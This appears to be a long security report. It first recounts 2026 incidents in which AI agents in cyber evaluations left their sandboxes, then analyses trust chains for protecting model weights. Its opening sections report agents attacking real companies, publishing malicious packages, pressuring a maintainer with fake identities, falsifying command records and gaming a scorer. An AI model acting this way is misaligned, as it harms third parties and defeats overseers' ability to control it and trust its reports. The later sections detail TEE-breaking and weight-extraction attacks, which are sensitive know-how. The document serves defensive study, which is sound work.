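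The accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasises solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Many had already worked out their flags by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them as well. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

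This second failure affects anyone who relies on test results. Developers use these scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, and this scorer would have counted cheating as skill. An agent may also score below its real ability if it spends its time on a message board.

Agents also tried to change the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its scorers and monitors. The two statements may concern different records, but either way, an evaluator should keep a copy of the record where the agent cannot write to it.

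Agents also downloaded a private 731-megabyte dataset for a related hacking test, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Once answers are public, later models may learn them in training, which would make their scores on those tasks unreliable.

### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these runs, across three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April.

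All six involved an evaluation environment run by Irregular. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The three incidents went as follows:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of production data.
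- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to get further in.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The internal model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that its own target was real. Anthropic sees some sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents in different tests are not a controlled comparison.

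*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a CNN report that on 5 August Meta confirmed a similar breach. CTV News' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular says its customers' later disclosures all stem from the issue Anthropic first made public, which occurred in a single evaluation scenario. Its staff had checked the fictional company's name but missed the real domain. When several developers share a contractor, one mistake can affect all of them.

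Each company describes the cause a little differently. Meta attributes it to Irregular's misconfiguration, Anthropic to a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and Irregular to an unintended opening combined with a human oversight. Probably no one was clearly responsible for checking before the test that internet access was off. A program inside the sandbox could have tried to reach an outside address and cancelled the run if it got a response.

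Blocking connections is much easier than picking out the bad ones afterwards, and reading a sample of transcripts would have been a poor substitute. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 4 percent chance of including one. Reviewers would have to read about 55,000 to have a 95 percent chance. Automated monitors can read everything, but one that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless runs would raise 1,410 false alarms alongside the six real ones.

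### AISI's live-internet runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge across seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These rates are weak evidence of how the models would compare elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

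In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

AISI responded much faster than OpenAI did. Its security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within about an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the alert came from general network monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action, because AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider that decision soon enough as models improved.

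### Which controls would have helped

| Case | Isolation | Credentials | Monitoring | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandboxes shared a flawed service with a route to the internet | Many tests used the same credential | Existing reasoning monitors did not cover these tests | Staff saw early signs, but the rules on who should stop a test were unclear |
| Anthropic and Meta, with Irregular | Internet open by mistake | No known failure in the test setup | No live monitoring that caught the activity | Developer and contractor had different understandings of the setup |
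| AISI | Internet open by choice | Later agents could use accounts left by earlier ones | General monitoring only | Nobody had reviewed an old decision in time |

Existing technology could have prevented two of these three cases. Closing the connection would have stopped the attacks in Irregular's environment, and a list of approved destinations would probably have stopped most of AISI's. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents defeated a barrier that the company had tested. It supports the researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

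OpenAI now requires risky code to run in virtual machines with two separate layers of network isolation, so that a single failure should not let the code escape. High-risk tests can use only a cached internet service, which preserves some realism without a live connection. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring that can block actions.

Evaluators can switch off safeguards that change how a model behaves and keep external ones, such as a firewall, a monitor outside the sandbox or a separate credential for each agent. These external controls leave the model free to try anything against its assigned target, whereas behavioral safeguards can distort the measurement. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. Evaluators testing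 under those conditions would learn little about what the model can do without them.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a test. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also working on automatic shutdown in case nobody answers. The default should be to stop, because stopping a test by mistake wastes only some hours of computing.

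### The dispute over outside access

After these incidents, developers promised outsiders more access. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside staff who work within the developer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, Daily Sabah reported. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require the largest developers to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*.

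Every outsider also gives attackers another way in. If each outside organisation had a 2 percent chance per year of losing its credentials, a developer working with ten of them would face an 18 percent chance per year of at least one loss. These figures are illustrative, but the risk is real. Contractors obtained a key to Anthropic's models in April 2026. The evaluators would also be joining networks that are reportedly secured to about SL3, which already leaves them open to state attackers.

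This matters more if the outsider gets the weights themselves than if they get a key, which the developer can cancel. No outside evaluator is known to have stolen weights in any of the 2026 test incidents, and the largest incident happened inside OpenAI during its own test. The case for keeping outsiders away from the weights is therefore much stronger than for keeping them away from transcripts.

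Access does not guarantee independence either. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but it could remove non-public information from their report, and their scope excluded its own investigation process. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They also acknowledged that they made some drafting decisions partly because they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, with both required by law if necessary.

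### Three places to put an evaluator

An on-site room, like the one used in the METR and Redwood investigation, keeps the records and weights in the developer's building. Evaluators can question staff and ask for missing data. This helped METR and Redwood, as OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice and provided a fuller set of transcripts. However, the arrangement is slow and few people can take part. The SL5 draft would also make it awkward, because evaluators in a Red Zone would need either an escort from the company they were examining or clearance through its vetting. Vetting by a government or a licensing body would make it harder for a developer to choose its own examiners.

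With remote access, the evaluator logs in to a sealed environment at the developer's site. Transcripts and model outputs stay there, and the evaluator takes away only results that have passed a check. This suits routine testing because more specialists can join at shorter notice. But an attacker who takes over an evaluator's laptop can see whatever the evaluator sees, and nothing stops a dishonest evaluator from photographing the screen. The developer may also be able to read the evaluator's confidential tasks and train its next model to pass them.

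A TEE could protect both sides' secrets:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The hardware attests that it is running this program and nothing else.
3. The developer releases the key to the weights, and the evaluator releases the key to the tasks, each only to that TEE.
4. The program checks the weights against the hash of the model that the developer plans to release, runs the test and sends out a signed result.

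This would work best for lists of questions, such as a confidential test of weapons knowledge. It fits agents less well because their commands need a sandbox and a target, and running those next to the decrypted weights would be unwise. A TEE also doesn't stop an attack that leaves through an open network connection.

Its secrecy is also a drawback, because if only the final score leaves the TEE, nobody can see how the model earned it. In July, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted a flag that an agent had obtained by cheating, and people discovered the cheating only by reading the transcripts. For tests of agents, at least some evaluators need to read the full record, which for now means working in a room at the developer's site or over a closely guarded remote connection.

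## Specifying the trust chain

A TEE protects weights only if their key goes to the right TEE and nowhere else. The parties, keys and checks that ensure this make up the trust chain. To specify it, a developer writes down for each step:

- who vouches for something, and with which key
- what exactly they claim
- who checks the claim
- how long the claim stays valid
- what happens if the check fails

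Calling a system "encrypted" or "attested" leaves most of its trust chain unspecified. Encrypted weights are only as safe as whatever releases their key. If a key management service holds the key, a thief needs permission to use the service but doesn't need the key itself, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models inside TEEs. An attested system has signed a statement about its software, but the statement may be a month old, or nobody may have checked it against a list of approved software.

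*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for whoever receives an attestation: the signature must trace back to the chip maker, the software must match a trusted list, and the statement must be fresh. Passing all three checks shows only that approved software started in a genuine TEE.

### From the factory to the key

The trust chain begins at the factory, where the chip maker builds a secret identity key into each accelerator, for example by burning it into tiny fuses. The maker also signs a certificate for the matching public key. As long as the secret key stays in the chip, a signature made with it identifies one physical device.

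When the accelerator starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. Engineers call each hash a measurement and the whole process measured boot. In a common design, the chip combines the measurements in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite:

R<sub>new</sub> = H(R<sub>old</sub> ‖ H(next program))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. A malicious program can add more entries after it starts, but it can't remove its own entry. To hide, it would have to find an entry that returns the register to an approved value, which a good hash function makes infeasible.

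The SL5 draft also requires accelerators to reject firmware without the maker's signature. That check alone would accept an old version with a known flaw, since the maker signed that one too. The measurement shows which version is running, so the developer can withhold the key if that version is flawed.

Some chips use a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body. Before each layer of software starts, the layer below computes a secret for it from its hash and the lower layer's own secret, then hides that lower secret. Altered firmware gets a different secret, so it cannot sign with the original's keys even if it reports a false hash.

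Before releasing the key to the one-terabyte file, the key service sends the accelerator a random number it has never used before. The accelerator creates a temporary key pair inside its TEE, then signs its measurements, the random number and the temporary public key together.

A checking program compares the measurements with the approved values. If they match, the service encrypts the file's key with the temporary public key and sends back the encrypted result. Only the TEE that created that key pair has the private key, so the host computer and the network cannot read the reply they carry.

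### Roles and routes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, set out names for the parties in RFC 9334 (2023):

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The accelerator |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the approved measurements | The developer's software reviewers |
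| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the approved measurements | A checking program that the developer runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The key service |

An IETF draft on credentials for attested machines also treats a service that hands out keys as a relying party. IETF's *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to weights and other model information that needs stricter rules than ordinary answers. Both documents are drafts, not standards.

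RFC 9334 describes two routes for the evidence. In the background-check model, the accelerator sends its evidence to the key service, which forwards it to the verifier to be checked. In the passport model, the accelerator sends its evidence directly to the verifier and receives a signed token, which it can present until the token expires. Cohere, which develops language models, documents both routes for customers who send its models encrypted requests.

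A passport, meaning a reusable attestation token, saves work when a machine must be verified many times an hour. But an attacker who takes over the machine can use the token until it expires. Weights are loaded rarely enough that a key service can run a new check each time.

### The chain for the one-terabyte file

If each accelerator has 192 gigabytes of memory, the file needs at least six accelerators, which also have to check each other. The time limits in this table are illustrative.

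| Link | Who vouches, and with which key | Claim | Who checks | Valid for | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip identity | Chip maker, with its certificate key | This identity key belongs to an accelerator we made | Verifier | Life of the chip, unless the maker withdraws the certificate | No key, and staff remove the accelerator |
| 2. Firmware | Chip maker, with its firmware key | We released this firmware | Accelerator's root of trust | Until the maker withdraws the version | Accelerator does not start |
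| 3. Running software | Accelerator, with its attestation key | This software has started, and this temporary key belongs to it | Verifier | One request | No key, and security staff get an alert |
| 4. Approved list | Two reviewers, each with a signing key | We reviewed the software with these hashes | Verifier | 30 days | Verifier approves nothing |
| 5. Result | Verifier, with its signing key | This accelerator matches the list | Key service | Five minutes | No key |
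| 6. Release policy | Three of five custodians, each with a signing key | The service may release this file's key on these conditions | Hardware security module | Until custodians replace it | Module keeps the old policy |
| 7. Key service | Developer's certificate authority, with its certificate key | This public key belongs to our key service | Accelerator | 24 hours | Accelerator ends the connection |
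| 8. Weights | Developer, with its model-signing key | These are the approved weights | Accelerator's TEE | Until the developer retires the model | TEE discards the file |
| 9. Other accelerators | Each accelerator, with its attestation key | Same as link 3 | The accelerators it exchanges data with | One session | Accelerators exchange no data |

Removing one link at a time shows what each is for:

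| Missing check | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|
| 1. Chip identity | An ordinary program can pose as an accelerator, sign a perfect statement with a key it made up, and receive the file's key |
| 2. Firmware | Someone who controls the host can install altered firmware. Attestation reveals this if the root of trust measures the firmware, but otherwise the firmware can report false measurements |
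| 3. Random number | Someone who extracted a temporary private key from an earlier session can send that session's statement again and obtain the file's key |
| 3. Temporary key | Someone on the network can pass along a genuine accelerator's statement and keep the reply, including a readable key |
| 4. Approved list | Any program on a genuine accelerator gets the key, including one written to copy the weights out |
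| 5. Result | Someone on the network can forge a pass without owning an accelerator |
| 6. Release policy | Anyone who can change the key service's settings can give themselves access |
| 7. Key service | A false service can give the accelerator a key to a file of the attacker's choice, though link 8 should still reject the file |
| 8. Weights | Someone who has the file's key can substitute altered weights, for example to sabotage research |
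| 9. Other accelerators | An impostor receives another accelerator's share of the weights, about a sixth of the file if six share it evenly |

Most of these gaps expose the entire file, however well the other links work. The last column of the chain table matters as much as the checks. If the verifier crashes during an important training run, staff will be tempted to release the key without it, and an attacker who knows this only has to crash the verifier. *Required Capabilities*, part of NVIDIA's guidance on protecting models, therefore requires a system to refuse the key whenever evidence, approved values or policy do not match.

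### Accelerators that do not trust their host

Link 9 comes from the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators in a weight enclave to authenticate each other before they exchange data, without relying on the host, the ordinary computer they plug into. The host runs a large operating system that administrators can log in to. If accelerators relied on the host to identify each other, whoever controlled it could pass off a fake device as a genuine accelerator.

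Two accelerators could verify each other without relying on the host. Each would send the other a random number and check the signed reply against the chip maker's certificate and the developer's approved list. The two would then agree on an encryption key. The number of pairs rises from 15 with six accelerators to 499,500 with 1,000, so a large cluster would probably check only accelerators that exchange data directly, or give each one a short-lived token from a common verifier.

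The draft also requires the accelerator to control who can read its memory. It must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting its results before restoring that access. The host must not be able to override this, even with administrator rights.

NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators fall short here because they rely on a TEE in the host's processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's white paper distinguishes this two-TEE design from one with a single TEE, in which only the accelerator can obtain the key and the host passes along data it cannot read. In the two-TEE design, the processor's TEE decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

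Using a TEE in both the processor and the accelerator adds links to the trust chain. A serious flaw in the processor's TEE could expose the weights even if the accelerator worked perfectly. NVIDIA requires fresh evidence about the processor, the accelerator, their firmware, the launch configuration and the guest image (the software inside the protected virtual machine). In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's provider builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the model and sets the release policy, while the machines' operator configures the firmware, the host and the accelerator's protected mode.

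Developers can also connect an accelerator that lacks a TEE to a processor that has one. The weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not fully secure.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, removes the processor from the trust chain. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and its firmware attests to the sequence of tasks it runs. This suggests that chip makers could close the gap, but a research design is far from a product that developers can buy by the thousand. Such features take years to develop, and customers have to request them before a chip's architecture is fixed. The SL5 draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

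### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE. They compare three places for the key service:

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service | Most convenient, and may already support attestation | The provider, or someone who takes over the developer's cloud account, can change the release policy |
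| A machine that belongs to the developer | Someone who takes over the cloud account cannot edit the policy | The developer has to build the service, secure its connection and check attestations correctly |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

In their example, an attacker takes over an administrator's account at Amazon Web Services and finds the encrypted weights in storage. The attacker then edits the key's policy to gain permission to decrypt them. Attestation would still work for every legitimate machine, but the attacker could decrypt the weights without it.

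According to the white paper, RAND's recommendations effectively require the key service to run inside the TEE for models that need SL4 or SL5. For especially risky models, the paper also suggests keeping the service offline except when a machine has to decrypt the weights. If loading took 15 minutes once a week, the service would be reachable 0.15 percent of the time. This approach suits a stable deployment better than a research cluster that loads new models all day.

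Link 4 has another weakness. Reviewers read source code, but accelerators run compiled programs, so an attacker who controls the build machine can add code that no reviewer sees. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source separately and compare the outputs bit for bit. If one build machine has added code, its output will differ from the others.

The white paper sets out design principles but does not report how Anthropic runs its own models, so it is weak evidence of how much of this chain any developer has in place.

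### Weights on a customer's machines

The chain is harder to secure when a developer sends encrypted weights to a customer to run on the customer's own equipment. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* recommends that developers release weights and keys only after a verifier has approved both the machine and the components it will load. Both checks are needed because an approved machine can load a poisoned file, and a trusted file can run on a compromised machine.

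Microsoft applies the same test to the systems that build those components. A build system must supply evidence of what it was running, and so must whatever produced that system, back to hardware that the verifier accepts. This goes further than a developer's signature, which shows where a file came from but may show nothing about the state of the machine that made it.

Microsoft also treats each release as a lease, which the machine must renew with fresh evidence. A site without a network connection cannot get live updates about withdrawn approvals. Risky operations there should wait unless local hardware can protect the weights and provide acceptable evidence.

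In 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE proposed the Weight Custody Manifest, a format for such arrangements. The developer preview includes a specification, a software kit and a public test suite, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). The manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it.

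OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, explains the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key service keeps its own record of which manifest to accept. Otherwise an attacker could write a permissive manifest, sign it with their own keys and submit it with a request. After the service releases the key, the customer's machine has to renew its authorisation on schedule, or stop serving the model and wipe the key. Siddique acknowledges that a state change in the software kit does not prove that a real machine has wiped its memory.

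There is little public evidence for the design so far. Siddique ran an example in which the service released a key for approved software and refused it for altered software, but the attestations were synthetic and the key was a placeholder. The test suite's 91 cases also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of accelerators. They are useful for testing the decision logic, but they do not test the hardware.

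OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers. This would be stronger evidence if someone outside the company repeated it. Help Net Security points out that the manifest cannot detect when an attacker has extracted a signing key from a chip, because the attacker's signatures would be valid.

### When the developer approves its own software

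In the running example, the developer operates the verifier and also signs the approved list. This is less of a conflict of interest than it may appear when the goal is preventing theft, because the developer wants to keep its own weights. But a single employee or stolen account could control both the verifier and the list. An engineer who could add a hash to the list could approve a program that copies the weights, and that program would pass every check in the chain.

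The developer can reduce this risk by giving the jobs to different people. Reviewers who sign the list should not administer the verifier, and neither they nor the verifier's administrators should be able to change the release policy without the custodians. The verifier should also refuse software running in debug mode, which lets an operator look inside the TEE.

The same arrangement proves very little to an outsider, such as an evaluator who wants to know that the model it tested is the one customers use, with the same classifiers. The developer could approve any software it liked, and the verifier would correctly report that approved software was running.

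To learn more, the evaluator would need to run its own verifier, check the accelerator's evidence directly against the chip maker's certificate, and keep its own list of hashes. It would also need to see the source code and reproduce the build to know what code the hashes correspond to. The weights could remain secret because the evaluator would only need to compare their hash.

An outside body could instead hold one of the signatures on the release policy, much as the custodian does in OPAQUE's design. The developer could not then approve new software alone, which would give the outside body real control but also let it delay an urgent security fix. The developer should therefore be able to withdraw a flawed version by itself, even if the model then stays offline until the outside body signs the replacement.

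### When approved operations leak the weights

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If an approved application has a function for exporting weights, an attested copy has it too, as Siddique notes in the Agentic AI Foundation article. Reviewers have a good chance of finding such a function, but a composition attack is harder to spot because each operation looks harmless by itself.

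Suppose the target is a single table of weights, with 2 and 5 in its top row and 7 and 1 in its bottom row. Multiplying the input (1, 0) by the table gives (2 × 1 + 5 × 0, 7 × 1 + 1 × 0), or (2, 7), which is the table's first column. The input (0, 1) gives (5, 1), the second column, so two inputs reveal the whole table.

A customer normally can't see the result of a single multiplication, because it passes through many more layers before it leaves the model. But the host usually tells the accelerator which operations to run, so a compromised host could have it run one multiplication and return the result, skipping the remaining layers. Multiplying and returning a result are both approved operations, and the attestation looks normal because it covers which software was started, not the order in which operations run.

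A table with 16,384 rows and columns would take 16,384 such inputs and hold about 268 megabytes at one byte per weight. In a weight enclave, the cap on outgoing data would still limit the damage, since one table would take about two and a half days to leave at 10 kilobits per second. A developer that sends its model to a customer's data centre does not control the outgoing link there, so it depends much more on the accelerator to stop the attack.

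Thiergart and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations or merging them into larger ones. These remedies are easiest to apply to inference, which repeats nearly the same steps for every token. Merged operations keep intermediate results away from the host and require no new hardware from the chip maker, though they may be more complicated to write. A fixed order needs firmware support, and it fails if the approved order itself returns the result of a single multiplication.

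Training programs change more often, and interpretability researchers need the intermediate results that these remedies would hide. The SL5 draft lists the feasibility of both remedies for training and interpretability as an open question. Until someone answers it, a developer could run interpretability work on separate accelerators, with looser rules on operations and a tighter cap on outgoing data.

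## Provenance of the chips that hold the keys

Every check in a trust chain depends on chips that hold secret keys. If an attacker extracts a key from its chip, or substitutes their own chip, the checks can all pass while the weights go to the wrong machine. A developer therefore needs to know where each chip came from and who has handled it since.

"Custody silicon" is a descriptive label, not a standard term, for the chips that hold or use keys able to decrypt the weights. When the developer loads the one-terabyte file, it covers these chips:

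| Chip | Where it is | What it holds or uses |
|---|---|---|
| Processor in the hardware security module | Key service | The master key that unlocks the file's key |
| Roots of trust | Servers and accelerators | Identity keys that sign attestations, which lead the key service to release the file's key |
| Host processor | The computer the accelerators plug into | Its own attestation key and, in designs with two TEEs, the file's key |
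| Accelerators | Weight enclave | Temporary private keys, the file's key and the decrypted weights |

Disks and network cards are outside the definition as long as they handle only encrypted weights. The devices that custodians use to sign changes to the release policy are a borderline case. They cannot decrypt anything, but three of them together could be used to approve a policy that releases the key to an attacker, so a developer should probably buy them as carefully as the chips that hold the keys.

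### Four claims about a chip

When a supplier calls a chip "trusted", it may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one says little about the others.

| Claim | Main evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | The maker's certificate for the chip's identity key | The design has a flaw, or a thief has the chip |
| Its design is sound | Outside review, tests, published designs | The factory built something different |
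| Nobody altered it on the way | Signed parts lists, seals, inspection, sample teardown | The alteration is too small or too rare to find |
| It is where its owner thinks | A register of the devices in each data centre | Someone moved the device or made a false entry |

A device certificate is the easiest evidence to check, since a program can verify it every time a chip requests a key. But it is reliable only if the maker protects the chips' identity keys, because anyone who copied them at the factory could imitate real chips. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell. If so, a theft or a court order could expose those keys years after the sale.

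A signed parts list covers the whole server. The server's maker records the identifier of each part and signs the list before shipping. When the server arrives, the buyer's software reads the identifiers and compares them with the list. This catches a swapped accelerator but not an extra part that has no identifier, so somebody also has to check the seals and look inside.

Open-source designs for roots of trust, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, let outsiders inspect the circuit for flaws, but a buyer still needs evidence that the factory built the published circuit. A root of trust is also only a small part of an accelerator, and the design of the rest usually remains secret.

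The most thorough check for alterations is to take a chip apart layer by layer and compare it with its design. This destroys the chip, so a buyer can do it only to a sample. Suppose a developer receives 1,000 accelerators and takes 20 apart. If someone altered 100 of them, the sample has an 88 percent chance of including at least one. If someone altered only one, the chance is 2 percent. Teardown is therefore likely to catch alterations that affect much of a delivery, but a spy may need only one carefully targeted chip, which a sample would probably miss.

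### What the SL5 draft and NIST ask of buyers

Thiergart and colleagues devote 14 controls in the SL5 draft to buying equipment and managing its supply chain. Ten of them mostly tell companies to apply Special Publication 800-161, NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk. From that guidance the draft takes the following requirements:

- Keep an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how critical they are, and assess all of them continuously against the same criteria.
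- Use several suppliers for critical parts where possible.
- Put the same security terms in subcontractors' contracts, and investigate fourth- and fifth-party suppliers.
- Screen the outside staff who can reach hardware development or critical parts.
- Buy from lists of qualified bidders and manufacturers, to keep out counterfeits.
- Inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

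The draft's own controls cover accelerators. Purchase contracts must require a root of trust with an identity key from the factory, memory isolation controlled by the accelerator, encrypted links, attestation and protection against tampering. Buyers must agree these requirements with the chip maker by tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory.

Before accepting a delivery, the company tests a sample of the accelerators. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestations are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. These tests are suited to checking the second claim in the table, since a design flaw shows up in every chip. They are much weaker evidence that nobody altered a particular chip, because an altered chip could still pass all three checks.

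The draft also calls for tamper protection wherever data is unencrypted, including the compute cores, and suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects an attack. Chip makers are supposed to guard against tampering during design, manufacture and integration, because someone who modifies a chip in the factory can install a backdoor that bypasses every other control.

The draft is a sensible checklist, but a company could follow it and still do very little. It doesn't specify how many accelerators to test, how often to inspect them or how to confirm that a maker's own precautions work. The inventory it requires lists suppliers, not individual devices and their locations, though the government standards it builds on may also call for a device inventory. The draft also mentions the Trusted Foundry programme, under which the US government approves chip suppliers, but private companies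 can use the programme only when working on a government contract.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, academics published three attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in Intel and AMD server processors. All three use an interposer, a device that sits between a processor and its memory. Together, the attacks broke Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP.

| Attack | Memory type and products | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
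|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4; Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4; Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | The ability to corrupt or replay protected memory and, on SGX, to read and write it |
| TEE.fail | DDR5; Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations, in about 15 minutes on Intel |

Teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail, and KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. TEE.fail is the most serious for current servers because it works on DDR5, the newer type of memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status, according to The Hacker News (2025).

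An attacker with a stolen key can sign anything. The forum post describes a forged TDX attestation that contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The WireTap researchers used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received a secret that its trusted machines share.

SecurityWeek reported that attackers can also use the stolen keys to run AI workloads on accelerators without any TEE protection while appearing to use NVIDIA's confidential computing. This is possible because the design relies on two TEEs, and attackers can now forge the host processor's signature.

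Battering RAM is a different problem because the device can stay in the server. According to its inventors' website, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the device behaves normally at startup, "passing all trust checks", and turns malicious later at the flip of a switch. ITdaily calls it a supply-chain attack, which fits because someone could install the device before the server reaches its buyer. The device probably wouldn't appear on a parts list.

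Neither chip maker plans a full repair. Intel says its memory encryption was never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access. It did not plan to assign WireTap or Battering RAM a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it says an integrity mode on some newer processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM. On TEE.fail, Intel said its position had not changed. According to the forum post, AMD also considers such attacks out of scope and plans no firmware updates, and Intel can't fix its memory encryption with a software update. Affected processors will therefore stay vulnerable for as long as they are in use.

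The chip makers have a point, since they excluded physical attacks from the start. But a buyer who sees "trusted" in an attestation result is unlikely to think of that exclusion. The low price of the equipment makes the exclusion harder to ignore, since even RAND's weakest class of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend. RAND's experts had rated breaking a chip's physical protection as hard even for states, but the interposers don't break into the chip. The skill to build one and the access to use it are still hard to get, and in a well-guarded data centre the access is by far the harder part.

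### Genuine chips in the wrong hands

An attacker does not need to enter the data centre to get a key, however. They can buy a genuine server and take as long as they like with it at home. Suppose the key service accepts any host processor that Intel made, and the attacker has extracted the key of one:

1. The service sends a random number.
2. The attacker writes a false report with the approved measurements, the random number and a temporary public key of their own.
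3. They sign it with the extracted key.
4. The verifier finds a valid certificate, approved software and a fresh number.
5. The service encrypts the file's key so that only the attacker can open it.

This exchange looks normal because the processor and its key are genuine. A valid signature shows that it was made with a real chip's key, but not that someone trustworthy has the chip, or even that the chip itself made the signature.

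A weight enclave provides some protection here because an outsider can't reach its key service and has no copy of the encrypted file. The danger is greater when a developer rents cloud machines or sends encrypted weights to a customer, because requests for the key then come from outside.

The forum post illustrates how little an attestation can prove about location. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, so the post's author could run it in a basement and get a TDX attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre. At the time of the post, Google did not sign anything that tied these attestations to its buildings, although it was reportedly working on this. Microsoft's Azure did provide such a signature, but the underlying hardware attestation covered Microsoft's own software layer, not the customer's system.

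Shipping documents are not much more reliable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that US authorities dismantled a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025. The network falsified paperwork to hide where the accelerators were going. The accelerators were real, so their certificates presumably remained valid wherever they ended up.

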